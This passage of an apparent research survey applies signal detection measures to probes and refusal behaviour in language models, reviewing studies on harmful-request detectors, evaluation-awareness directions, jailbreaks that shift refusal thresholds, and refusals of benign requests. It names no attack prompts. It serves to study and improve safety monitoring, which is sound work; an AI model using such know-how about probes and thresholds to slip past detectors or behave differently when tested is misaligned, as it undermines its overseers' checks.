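When a researcher tests probes on 32 layers and reports only the best score, that score is partly due to luck. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict whether medical answers were correct, then retrained them on randomly shuffled labels, which leave nothing to learn. The shuffled probes had an average AUROC of 0.488 across all layers. At the best layer for each of 16 combinations of model and writing style, they averaged about 0.56, with a maximum of 0.622. The probes trained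 on real labels scored between 0.71 and 0.77, so picking the best layer by chance could account for a noticeable part of the difference between their scores and 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

The remedy is a third set of prompts. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chose the layer on another 50 of each, and tested on the rest, which included three datasets absent from both earlier steps. Every other choice based on scores, such as the token position, α and the threshold, should also be made on the third set. *The Entanglement Wall* set its thresholds on a selection set to catch about 95% of harmful requests. On 320 new harmful requests from the same dataset, these thresholds caught between 94.4% and 97.8%, depending on the model.

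Testing the chosen layer on separate data gives an unbiased score for that layer, but doesn't show that it is better than the others. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to detect whether a model registers that it is being tested. Resampling the test items moved the best layer across 26% of the model's depth in the median case and across 83% in the worst. When many layers score almost equally well, a claim about which one is best has little support. The choice of layer can still matter. In Llorente-Saguer's Qwen2.5 models, AUROC fell below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20 and recovered near the end.

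### Paraphrases, pairs and confidence intervals

Prompts often come in families. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) has 900 data points per model, but they come from 300 requests, each in three wordings. If one wording is in the training set and another is in the test set, a probe can do well by recognising the request. AdvBench carries the same risk because it contains many near-duplicates. All members of a family therefore belong in the same fold, which is one of the portions of the data that take turns as the test set. *The Entanglement Wall* keeps both halves of each matched pair together. Grouping sometimes makes little difference. Noël's 400 test items contained only five repeats, and grouping them changed the AUROC of a word-based classifier from 0.994 to 0.993.

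Confidence intervals will also be too narrow if the calculation treats members of the same family as independent. With three wordings per request and a correlation of 0.8 between them, 900 data points carry about as much information as 346 independent ones. Gondil asked models to predict whether they would refuse, and reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 95.7% of the time, with a 95% interval from 94.4% to 96.9%. An interval from 900 independent answers would be about that wide. If the three wordings of a request always gave the same result, the interval should be about 1.7 times as wide.

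A bootstrap by family avoids this. It draws families at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test set, keeps every member of each family drawn, and recomputes d′ or AUROC. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *The Entanglement Wall* did this with 10,000 repetitions. With 70 matched pairs, its intervals for AUROC were about 0.11 wide, which is too wide to rank models whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

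An interval computed by resampling only the test prompts doesn't include the uncertainty in the direction. To include it, the researcher also has to resample the training prompts and refit the direction each time. The researcher has to split the prompts into training and test sets before resampling, or copies of the same prompt will end up in both sets.

Some measures need many more prompts than others to estimate precisely. For the base version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llorente-Saguer reports an AUROC of 0.974 (interval 0.966 to 0.980). The share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false alarm rate was 66% (interval 50% to 76%). The test set had 750 benign prompts, so the seven or eight that scored highest determined the threshold.

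Separation is also hard to estimate when few harmful requests succeed. In *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, Xu added an optimised suffix to harmful requests and built a detector to distinguish those that Llama-3.2-1B answered from those it refused. The model rarely complied, so the test set had 14 answered requests and 226 refused ones. The AUROC was 0.960, with a standard error of about 0.04 by the usual approximation. One standard error either way gives a range from 0.92 to almost 1, which corresponds to a separation between 2 and nearly 4. Xu's accuracy and F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) imply that the detector flagged 13 of the 14 answered requests and 27 refused ones, so about two-thirds of the requests it flagged had been refused.

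### Rates of 0 and 1

Behavioral d′ has a problem of its own. If a model refuses all 100 harmful requests in a test, the hit rate is 1, z(1) is infinite, and so is d′. The log-linear correction adds half a case to each count. With h hits and m misses,

H = (h + 0.5) / (h + m + 1)

and the false alarm rate gets the same treatment. A perfect 100 out of 100 becomes 0.995. Gupta and Tanwisuth apply this correction to refusals. The main alternative replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials behind the rate, and leaves all other rates alone.

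*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values* (Hautus, 1995) compared the log-linear and 1/(2N) rules by simulation. The log-linear rule was usually more accurate and always underestimated d′, while the 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction. With 100 trials, a true d′ of 3 and a false alarm rate of 5%, the average estimate was 3.12 under the 1/(2N) rule and 2.98 under the log-linear rule. Both rules were inaccurate when the threshold was extreme. For a true d′ of 1 and a false alarm rate of 95%, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average estimate of only 0.56. A model that refuses nearly everything would therefore seem worse at telling the groups apart than it is.

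The correction also limits d′ to a maximum that depends on the number of prompts. A model that makes no errors gets a d′ of 3.96 on 20 prompts per group, 5.16 on 100 and 6.58 on 1,000. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested ten models on the full HarmBench and XSTest sets and three expensive frontier models on a smaller sample of XSTest, and they caution against comparing absolute d′ between models because the items differed. When they repeated the analysis on matching subsets, the values of d′ changed, but the main effects on the criterion kept their direction.

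A ceiling on one rate can make d′ misleading as well. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to distinguish word pairs they had produced from pairs they had been given. Every model recognised all of its own pairs, so every hit rate was about 0.997 after correction, and d′ differed between models only because their false-alarm rates differed. Similarly, if several chat models all refused every harmful request, their d′ values would differ only because of how often they refused harmless ones.

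### When AUROC is close to 1

AUROC barely changes once d′ passes 4, and the change may be undetectable in a small sample. With 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, there are 10,000 pairs of one harmful and one benign prompt. If d′ is 4, the benign prompt scores higher in about 23 of these pairs on average. If d′ is 6, the average is 0.1, so most samples give an AUROC of exactly 1, which doesn't show how far d′ is above 4.

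Internal scores still give a d′ in such cases, since means and standard deviations have no upper limit. But converting a large d′ into error rates requires assuming normal tails where the sample has no prompts. Harder benign prompts bring the groups closer and make errors common enough to count. A hit rate at a fixed low false alarm rate is also more sensitive than AUROC. Llorente-Saguer compared the difference in means with a direction tuned to rank harmful prompts above benign ones. The tuned direction raised average AUROC only from 0.975 to 0.982, but it raised the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false alarm rate from 71% to 80%. ShieldGemma, a 9-billion-parameter safety classifier from Google, had an AUROC of 0.94 on the same test set and caught 30% of harmful prompts at that false alarm rate.

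### Scores from different models

Raw distances between group means depend on the scale of each model's activations, which varies widely. *The Entanglement Wall* used the same method for five models, with a unit-length direction in each, and the thresholds ranged from 8.9 for a version of Llama 3.1 8B to 66.4 for Mistral 7B. d′ removes this difference in scale.

An estimated d′ still depends on the number of dimensions. The smallest Qwen2.5 model has activations of 896 numbers, against 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. With independent dimensions, 100 prompts per group and no real difference between the groups, d′ on the training prompts would be 4.2 in the smaller model and 9.1 in the larger one. On new prompts, the estimate is too low instead. If the true separation were 2 in both models, d′ would be 0.85 in the smaller and 0.43 in the larger. Using the same number of prompts for each model therefore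 does not guarantee a fair comparison. It is safer to refit each model's direction on 25, 50, 100 and more prompts, and to compare models only once d′ on new prompts has stopped rising in all of them.

A threshold set on one copy of a model may not work even on another copy of the same model. Developers often compress models by storing their weights with fewer bits, which can shift every score by a similar amount. When Varshney simulated such a shift, AUROC stayed at 0.804 because the ranking did not change, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 74% to 55%. Resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When Varshney weakened the signal instead of shifting the scores, AUROC fell, and a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of the lost accuracy.

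### Whether the direction is stable

Two samples of prompts will give two directions, and their cosine similarity shows how much of each is noise. Varshney gives a formula for the simplest check, which splits the sample into halves and fits a direction to each:

expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4q/(nρ²))

Here n is the number of prompts per group before the split, and ρ is the distance between the group means divided by the average standard deviation of a single coordinate. In the example with 4,096 dimensions, 100 prompts per group and a separation of 2, the directions estimated from the two halves would have a cosine similarity of only 0.02. With 50 dimensions, it would be 0.67.

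Real contrasts between AdvBench and Alpaca are far more stable than that. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 256 prompts per group, Varshney measured ρ between 33 and 61 depending on the layer, and the halves agreed at 0.98 to 0.99. (ρ would equal d′ only if activations varied equally in all directions.)

The split-half figure is the right baseline for comparing any two estimated directions, because even two estimates of the same direction have a cosine below 1. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses this baseline to compare directions that represent different kinds of medical error. Varshney used it to test whether compression moves the refusal direction. After compression to 4 bits, the direction had a cosine of 0.965 with the original, while directions estimated from two halves of the data within the compressed model had a cosine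 of 0.980 ± 0.005, so Varshney concludes that the direction rotated. At 8 bits, the cosine with the original was 0.9999, with no detectable movement.

Directions fitted to different samples can give similar scores even when the cosine between them is low. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) split 941 users into two halves and, for each half, fitted a direction for preferences between answers. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.37, but their scores correlated at 0.92 on new data, and their accuracy differed by 0.002. This can happen when two vectors differ mainly in coordinates that hardly vary from one input to the next. Agreement between the scores is what matters for measuring separation, but adding the direction to a model's activations, or removing it, requires a stable vector.

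High agreement between halves can also mislead, since both halves share every choice the researcher made. Noël built directions by contrasting prompts that announce a test with prompts that suggest ordinary use, wrapping the same task text in six wordings of each. Directions built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those built from different pairs of wordings had a similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68°. Among Qwen2.5 models, awareness of being tested appeared to rise with model size for 21 of the 36 pairs and fall for the other 15. More test items would not have resolved this disagreement. Noël estimates that a fair comparison of models needs about nine pairs of wordings, and more if the models differ less than earlier studies reported.

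Llorente-Saguer found that harm directions similarly depend on how token activations are combined. One method takes the largest value of each activation coordinate across the request's tokens. The other uses only the last token of the full prompt, including the fixed tokens added by the chat template, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. In four instruction-tuned models, the two methods gave directions 73° apart on average at the same layer. Each direction still separated harmful from benign prompts well when applied to the other method's activations, with AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99.

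Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the difference between the two directions. Varshney found that directions estimated from two halves of the prompts were only about 11° apart, using 89 prompts per group, a slightly larger model and the same two datasets. The first direction had also been tuned, but tuning moved a direction by only 9° on average in Llorente-Saguer's main experiments.

Llorente-Saguer then removed the last-token direction from the activations and fitted a new one. AUROC fell by between 0.19 and 0.40 with last-token activations, but changed by at most 0.02 with the largest values over all tokens. The two methods may be detecting separate signals, which would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal are readable at different tokens. They may also be detecting the same signal in different ways, and the angles don't distinguish between these explanations.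 Either way, the measured separation between harmful and benign requests in a model depends on how the researcher combines the activations.

### Controls

Refitting on shuffled labels shows what a method produces when the labels are unrelated to the activations. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the standard version, which permutes the training labels, leaves the activations and test labels unchanged, and refits. The shuffled run must repeat every step of the real run, including the choice of layer. Noël applied this to published scores for awareness of being tested, each of which was the best value over all layers. Directions built from shuffled labels reached between 70% and 116% of the published values. For matched pairs, the equivalent is to choose at random which member of each pair to label harmful, which keeps the pairs intact.

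Comparing a fitted direction with random ones shows how much of the separation is particular to the fitted direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) drew ten random directions per layer in six models and found AUROC near 0.5 throughout, while Llorente-Saguer's random directions scored between 0.54 and 0.74 on harmful and benign prompts. Part of the difference arises because Llorente-Saguer reversed the sign of any random direction that scored below 0.5, so no score could fall below that. The prompts matter too. Varshney's values of ρ imply that AdvBench and Alpaca differ by about 0.8 to 1.6 standard deviations along a typical random direction, which is enough for an AUROC above 0.7. When two datasets differ along almost every direction, a high score along one direction is weak evidence that the direction has much to do with harm.

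The third control is a classifier that uses only the prompt's text. Before removing final punctuation, Llorente-Saguer found that whether a prompt ended in a punctuation mark distinguished AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC above 0.99, because AdvBench prompts end in a full stop and most Alpaca prompts do not. Word counts can do almost as well even without the punctuation. To make the comparison fair, *The Entanglement Wall* trains its text classifiers on the same 200 prompts as the activation probe, tunes them on the same selection set and evaluates them on the same test set. These classifiers use TF-IDF, which counts words or short strings of characters and gives less weight to common ones. If the text classifier does as well as the probe, the test cannot show that the probe detects anything beyond vocabulary. The model may still represent harm, but showing this would require prompts that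 can't be classified by their words alone.

### A procedure

1. Write down the contrast, the token position and the way of combining tokens before looking at any scores. Remove differences in punctuation and formatting, and group paraphrases, matched pairs and near-duplicates into families.
2. Divide the families into a training set, a selection set and a test set. Keep at least one dataset for the test alone.
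3. Fit a direction at every layer on the training set. Use the selection set to choose the layer, the amount of shrinkage and the threshold, then freeze them.
4. Score the test set once. Report d_a with the mean and standard deviation of each group, AUROC, and the hit rate at a stated low false alarm rate.
5. Bootstrap by family for the intervals, refitting the direction on resampled training families.
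6. Repeat the fit with a quarter and half of the training prompts. If the test score is still rising at the full number, treat it as a lower bound.
7. Compare directions and scores from two halves of the training set, then repeat the analysis with a second way of combining tokens.
8. Run shuffled labels, at least 20 random directions and a text classifier through steps 2 to 4.
9. For behavioral d′, count refusals on the same test prompts for every model and apply the log-linear correction to all the rates, including those that are not 0 or 1.

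## Experiments on refusal decisions: better discrimination or a moved threshold

Researchers can measure behavioral d′ in commercial models as well as open ones, because it doesn't require access to a model's internals. They count refusals of harmful and benign requests, change the model or the prompt, and count again to see whether d′, c or both have changed.

### Refusals under different system prompts

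Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote eight families of system prompt, each with a different priority. For example, the priority is preventing harm in the Refuse family, helping directly in the Answer family, and checking unclear requests in the Clarify family. They wrote each family at three levels of clarity. At the vague level they only named the priority, at the explicit level they added when it applies, and at the most detailed level they also added what to do in uncertain cases. They used three wordings for each level, which made 72 prompts in total. Each of the 13 models received the same requests under every prompt, so differences in results between prompts could not come from the requests.

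They then used partial η² to measure how much of the variation in d′ and c each factor explained. Partial η² is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that no factor explains.

| Factor | Partial η² for d′ | Partial η² for c |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

Models differed greatly in both d′ and c, but prompts mostly affected c. All 13 models refused more readily under Refuse prompts (average c of 0.30) than under Answer prompts (0.55). Adding detail lowered the average c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

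The prompt families also differed in d′, from 2.25 for Evidence prompts, which discourage guessing, to 2.46 for Answer prompts. This gap of 0.21 is almost as large as the 0.25 gap in c, but it affects refusals less because only half of d′ enters each rate. In a model with a d′ of 2.4, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 raises refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of benign ones from 4% to 7%. With c at 0.43, raising d′ from 2.25 to 2.46 raises refusals of harmful requests from 76% to 79% and lowers refusals of benign ones from 6% to 5%.

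The three frontier models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest d′ of all 13 models (4.08), followed by GPT-6 Astra (3.14), and Claude Opus 5.5 had a d′ of 2.88. Only eight of the 28 requests common to all 13 models are unsafe. A model that refused seven of those eight instead of six would gain about 0.5 in d′, more than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. But the finding about prompts rests on the ten models that received all 850 requests, where prompt family had a partial η² of 0.063 for d′ and 0.360 for c.

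Only outright refusals counted as refusals. If a model declined a harmful request but offered a safe alternative, or asked what the user meant, the reply counted as a miss. This rule can change d′ substantially. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests outright, offers safe alternatives for the other 20, and refuses 5 of 100 benign requests. Its d′ is 2.4, but it would be 4.2 if the safe alternatives counted as hits.

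A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, sorted the replies, and it was poor at spotting safe alternatives. A human rater who checked 105 replies labeled 27 as safe alternatives, and Llama gave only five of those the same label. Agreement on refusals was better, at 18 of 21. Gupta and Tanwisuth say that their d′ measures refusal behavior and does not directly measure whether a model recognizes harm.

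### Decisions about whether to act

Dong and colleagues studied whether 44 open models could tell when an action is warranted. Their questions are about acting rather than refusing harm, but unlike refusal benchmarks, they provide a scale of evidence with the same zero point for every model.

Each of their 1,880 questions describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool would be wise. A whole number v gives the state of the situation, with 0 as normal. The tool changes the state by δμ, where δ is the direction (+1 or −1) and μ the strength (1 to 3). The evidence for using it is

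ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

which is how much closer the tool brings the situation to normal. The right answer is Yes if ΔU is above 0. A very dry room has v = −2, and a humidifier that adds 2 brings it to 0, so ΔU is 2. An industrial dehumidifier that removes 3 takes the same room to −5, so ΔU is −3. In a dangerously wet room the right answers are reversed, although the model needs the same knowledge about the two tools.

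Dong and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's answers:

P(Yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ))

The slope a measures sensitivity, since a steeper curve means that the answers depend more on the evidence. The crossing point τ, the score at which the curve reaches 50%, is the criterion. A positive τ means that the model says Yes less often than the rule warrants. Of the 21 models whose τ could be estimated well without extended reasoning, 18 had a positive τ. Size alone did not determine τ, since two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had values of +2.18 and −1.10.

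The curve fits the answers only roughly. The share of Yes answers jumped between ΔU = −1 and 0 and was flat on either side, so the models responded to whether a tool would make things worse but hardly to how much it would help. In nine of the 21 models, the share never reached 50% at any score, so τ for those models is the score at which the fitted curve would cross 50%. Dong and colleagues therefore rely only on the sign and rank of τ.

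A criterion can also reflect a bias towards one answer word. Dong and colleagues reversed the question, asking for instance whether using the tool would be a mistake, and found that four of the 16 models they tested were reluctant mainly because they were biased towards "No". Asking a model a yes-or-no question about whether a request is harmful could produce the same bias.

They next tried to move the criterion by adding a vector to the activations of five models, which they tested on When2Call, a benchmark about when to use a software tool. Mistral Small's tool calls rose from 37% of cases to 55%, and its criterion (c) fell from 0.39 to −0.13. Sensitivity (d′) changed little, partly because they considered only vector strengths that kept it within 25% of its original value.

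Distillation gives stronger evidence. Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate the answers they gave when steered, then tested them on new questions without the steering vector. In Qwen3-8B, the threshold τ fell from +2.33 to −2.11, while the sensitivity a rose from 0.47 to 0.55. None of the four models showed a significant change in sensitivity. The data rule out a change of more than 0.12 for two of them, but not for the other two. Training on the correct answers instead changed both parameters, raising a by about 0.5 to 1.2 and bringing τ close to 0.

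The criterion for acting seems to be at least partly separate from refusal. In three models, the steering vector kept over two-thirds of its effect on When2Call after Dong and colleagues removed its components along directions for refusal, sycophancy and engagement. Given these results, the threshold for refusing can plausibly move by itself too, but Dong and colleagues did not test refusals of harmful requests.

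### Predictions of refusal and factual answers

In Gondil's experiment, a hit means the model correctly predicted that it would refuse, so d′ measures how well the model predicts its own behavior. A model that refused every harmless request and answered every harmful one could still score perfectly if it predicted those responses correctly.

The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics and ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Gondil asked each model whether it would refuse a request, then made the same request in a fresh conversation.

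| Model | d′ | c | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% |

Llama had the second-highest d′ but the lowest accuracy. Its d′ and c imply that it predicted a refusal for about 22% of the requests it went on to answer, so its low accuracy came mainly from its threshold.

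Weapons were the hardest topic overall. Errors were most common on requests labelled "likely harmful". Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, was wrong about 20.7% of these and 9.0% of those labelled "borderline". Gondil explains that predicting compliance was usually right for borderline requests, which models almost never refused, but they refused 57% of the likely harmful ones.

Prediction was also poor for requests that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others (d′ between 0.5 and 2.1). Some of this error is unavoidable, because a model that gives the same prediction for all three wordings of such a request must be wrong at least once. Gondil also infers that models are rarely about equally likely to refuse or answer a request, because almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But three attempts can only give rates of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so this result is weak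 evidence of how ambiguous the requests were.

The definition of refusal also affected these results. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8% when partial refusals no longer counted as refusals, while Llama's barely changed.

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the theory to factual questions, with three models and 168,000 trials. The score was the average log-probability per token that a model gave to its own answer, and the two groups were correct and incorrect answers. Cacioli expected that raising the temperature, which makes a model choose its words more randomly, would move only the threshold, but it also raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.15 between the lowest and highest settings, even though the models gave fewer correct answers. Changing the temperature is a poor way to test for a moved threshold because it changes which answers a model produces, so the two groups are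 different at each setting.

Cacioli also found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions, with slopes as low as 0.52. If refusals have similar slopes, prompts that make a model less ready to refuse will seem to raise d′. Gupta and Tanwisuth's Answer prompts did have both a high c and a high d′. With a slope of 0.6, a threshold shift alone could explain at most about 0.13 of the 0.21 difference in d′ between Answer and Evidence prompts. Gupta and Tanwisuth's curves assume equal spreads, so they don't show the slope for refusals.

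### What a drop in refusals can mean

None of these experiments used jailbreaks, but they show that a model's readiness to respond can change while its discrimination stays about the same. A jailbreak that lowers the refusal rate may therefore have only moved the threshold. Researchers cannot rule this out by measuring only how often the model refuses harmful requests.

Whether a jailbreak moved the threshold or reduced discrimination matters for repairing the model. The earlier example model, with a d′ of 2, refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of benign ones until a jailbreak cuts its refusal rate on harmful requests to 50%. If only the threshold moved, moving it back restores both original rates. If the harmful scores dropped instead, reducing d′ from 2 to 1, refusing 84% of harmful requests again would mean refusing 50% of benign ones in the same wrapper.

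Researchers can test whether a jailbreak raised the refusal threshold or lowered the scores of harmful requests by applying the same jailbreak to benign requests, but this works badly if the model hardly ever refuses benign requests without it. For example, a model with a d′ of 4 and the threshold at the midpoint refuses 98% of harmful requests and 2.3% of benign ones. If a jailbreak lowers the first figure to 84%, refusals of benign requests should fall to 0.1% if the threshold rose, but stay at 2.3% if the harmful scores fell. In a sample of 100 benign requests, researchers would therefore expect about zero refusals in the first case and about two in the second. One sample in ten would contain no refusals even if the threshold had not moved.

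Testing with benign requests that look dangerous solves much of this problem. If their scores average one standard deviation below the threshold, the model refuses 16% of them before they are wrapped. It would then refuse about 16 of 100 wrapped requests if the threshold had not moved, and about two if it had.

According to *HARC*, some attacks suppress the harmfulness signal, some the refusal signal, and some both. Any of these could make refusals less discriminating, so even a clear fall in behavioral d′ is not enough to identify what changed inside the model.

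### Why refusals can discriminate less than activations

A model's activations can contain information about harm that doesn't affect its reply. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) compared harmful requests with benign counterparts in the same roleplay framing, and found that the contrast between their activations stayed strong at the request but weakened where the answer begins.

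An extreme threshold can also keep information in a model's activations from showing in its answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. Half did. The model answered YES every time, so its hit rate and false alarm rate were equal and its behavioral d′ was 0. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

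Most of that information had reached the output. Before answering, a model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and tokens with larger logits are more likely. The difference between the logits for YES and NO had an AUROC of 0.89 and a d′ of 1.72, compared with a d′ of 2.28 along the probe's direction. But the YES logit was larger on every problem, and the average difference was 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold. When Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on some types of problem and applied it to others, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it moved the average difference to the threshold.

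The formulas can separate d′ from c only if the model gives both kinds of answer. A chat model that complies with every request placed in a jailbreak wrapper produces counts as uninformative as 1,200 YES answers. We could not tell from the counts alone whether the model had stopped distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones.

But a moved threshold cannot explain every gap. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Probes reached a median d′ of 1.35 on short chat messages and 2.66 on newspaper text. The models' answers, measured by log-odds (the log-probability of "AI" minus that of "human"), often had a d′ near or below 0. Qwen3-8B after post-training had −1.01 on newspaper text. Moving a threshold leaves the order of the texts unchanged, so it cannot produce a negative d′. Some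 features of human writing were raising the model's log-odds for "AI".

The probes' success shows that the activations preserved differences between the texts, but not that the models had a general representation of AI authorship that their answers didn't reflect. The probes learned from labelled texts of the same kind as those they were tested on, and classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well. In the models where Laubrock tested it, a probe trained on newspaper text ranked the chat messages the wrong way round. Differences in style between AdvBench and Alpaca could likewise give a probe a higher d′ than the model's refusals.

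### What data would measure both

To compare internal and behavioral d′, a researcher must measure both on the same requests. A suitable set would contain matched pairs, with each request presented both plainly and inside the same jailbreak wrapper. For every prompt, the researcher would record the model's reply, how close it came to the opposite kind of reply, and the prompt's score along a direction fitted on other requests.

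That last measurement is easy when the answer is one word, because the log-odds provide it. Refusals can begin in many ways, so the researcher could instead sample perhaps 20 replies to each prompt and use the share that refuse. If that share doesn't vary, for example because the model complies in all 20 replies each time, the researcher would need to use the probabilities of typical refusal openings. Either measure gives a graded score for the model's tendency to refuse each prompt, and the researcher can use these scores to compute an AUROC and convert it to d′.

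Villuri and colleagues' scheme for diagnosing uninformative answers can then be adapted to refusals:

| Internal scores separate the groups | Tendency to refuse separates them | Actual refusals separate them | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The threshold is too far to one side |
| Yes | No | No | The information does not reach the decision |
| No | No | No | The probe finds no usable information about harm |

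They found a case close to the last row when they gave the same small model a task about following moves on a grid. The model again answered YES every time. On the longer paths, the AUROC was only 0.58 for the probe and 0.54 for the logit difference. A new threshold would not have helped, because both scores were barely better than chance at separating the cases where YES was correct from those where it was wrong.

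Real cases may fall between the rows, where the sizes of the two d′ values matter. Running the same requests under several system prompts, from strict to lenient, would give several pairs of hit and false alarm rates. If those prompts move only the threshold, the researcher can estimate the slope from the pairs and compute d_a for refusals. Comparing it with the internal d_a would then not require assuming equal spreads.

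## Probing studies of harmful and benign requests

Researchers have trained many probes to detect harmful requests, and the measured separation between harmful and benign requests ranges from almost complete to almost none. This variation comes mostly from the choice of requests and much less from the choice of model.

### Nine models and seven benchmarks

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, trained probes on nine chat models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, using prompts from seven safety benchmarks. They read the activation at the last token of the prompt in every layer and computed three margins from it:

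- The centroid margin is the distance to the average unsafe activation minus the distance to the average safe one.
- The nearest-neighbor margin is the average distance to the eight closest unsafe training prompts minus the average distance to the eight closest safe ones.
- The linear margin is the score from a logistic probe.

All three margins are positive when a prompt looks safe. Sim and Park summarized each margin's values across the layers with 13 numbers, such as its lowest value and the share of layers in which it is negative. They fitted a logistic regression to all 39 numbers. On new prompts from the same benchmarks, its AUROC averaged 0.955 across the nine models, compared with 0.941 for the best single-layer probe. Using only the numbers that describe a margin's position gave 0.954, and using only those that describe its movement towards the unsafe side gave 0.900.

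Under the normal model, an AUROC of 0.955 corresponds to a d_a of about 2.4. If the scores for safe and unsafe prompts have equal spreads, the probe should catch 77% of unsafe prompts at a 5% false alarm rate and 53% at 1%. It actually caught 75% and 41%, so the normal model was roughly right at 5% but overestimated the detection rate at 1%.

Before comparing methods, Sim and Park classed BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF as hard benchmarks. These emphasise prompts from real users and labels from human raters. On them, the probe's AUROC fell by about 0.07 to 0.883 (a d_a of 1.7), and it detected only 21% of unsafe prompts at a 1% false alarm rate. Some of this drop may come from the labels, since people disagree about borderline prompts.

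AUROC depended much more on the benchmark than on the model. When Sim and Park trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh, AUROC averaged 0.763 on BeaverTails and 0.996 on XSTest, which correspond to separations of 1.0 and 3.8. When all seven benchmarks were in both the training and test sets, AUROC ranged only from 0.939 to 0.964 across the nine models, or separations of 2.2 to 2.5. A comparison of two models tested on different benchmarks would therefore mostly reflect differences between the benchmarks.

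Sim and Park also tested each margin alone:

| Margin | AUROC, all benchmarks | AUROC, hard benchmarks included in training | AUROC, hard benchmark held out | Unsafe prompts caught at 5% false alarms, hard benchmark held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.883 | 0.836 | 0.837 | 37.5% |
| Nearest-neighbor | 0.942 | 0.858 | 0.789 | 20.2% |
| Linear | 0.950 | 0.881 | 0.825 | 33.8% |
| All three | 0.955 | 0.883 | 0.821 | 29.1% |

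The centroid margin performed worst on familiar benchmarks, but its performance did not drop when a hard benchmark was left out of the training data. In that case, it outperformed logistic regression, nearest neighbors, and all three methods combined. A likely reason is that logistic regression and nearest neighbors rely on details of the training benchmarks that are absent from a new one. The two middle columns are not perfectly comparable, because one covers the three hard benchmarks together and the other averages their separate results.

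Sim and Park measured this effect at each layer by dividing the gap between the group means by the square root of the summed variances. Multiplying their figures by √2 gives d_a. When they held out a hard benchmark, the linear margin's average d_a fell from 4.0 on the training prompts to 1.2 on the held-out ones, while the centroid margin's fell from 1.5 to 1.4. They attribute the linear margin's fall to the change of benchmark, but they computed the 4.0 on the prompts used to fit the probes, so sampling error inflates it. On new prompts from the training benchmarks, the linear margin's AUROC of 0.950 corresponds to a d_a of 2.3. The change of benchmark therefore probably explains less than half of the fall from 4.0 to 1.2.

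### Harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic

For *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz built 450 pairs of requests, matched to remove differences in topic. One request in each pair asks for a harmful action and the other for legitimate work. For example, one might ask for help deploying malware, and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair. The main test uses 70 of them.

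For each of five models, Schwarz fitted a difference-in-means direction to AdvBench and Alpaca, and set a threshold that caught about 95% of a separate set of AdvBench requests. He then applied the same direction and threshold to two tests. The broad test contrasts other AdvBench requests with the 250 safe questions from XSTest, and the matched test uses the 70 pairs. He does not report d′, so the values in the d′ columns below are converted from his AUROC figures, assuming normally distributed scores with equal variance.

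| Model | AUROC, broad | AUROC, matched | d′, broad | d′, matched | Harmful requests caught (of 70) | Legitimate requests blocked (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 4.1 | 0.7 | 70 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 70 | 68 |
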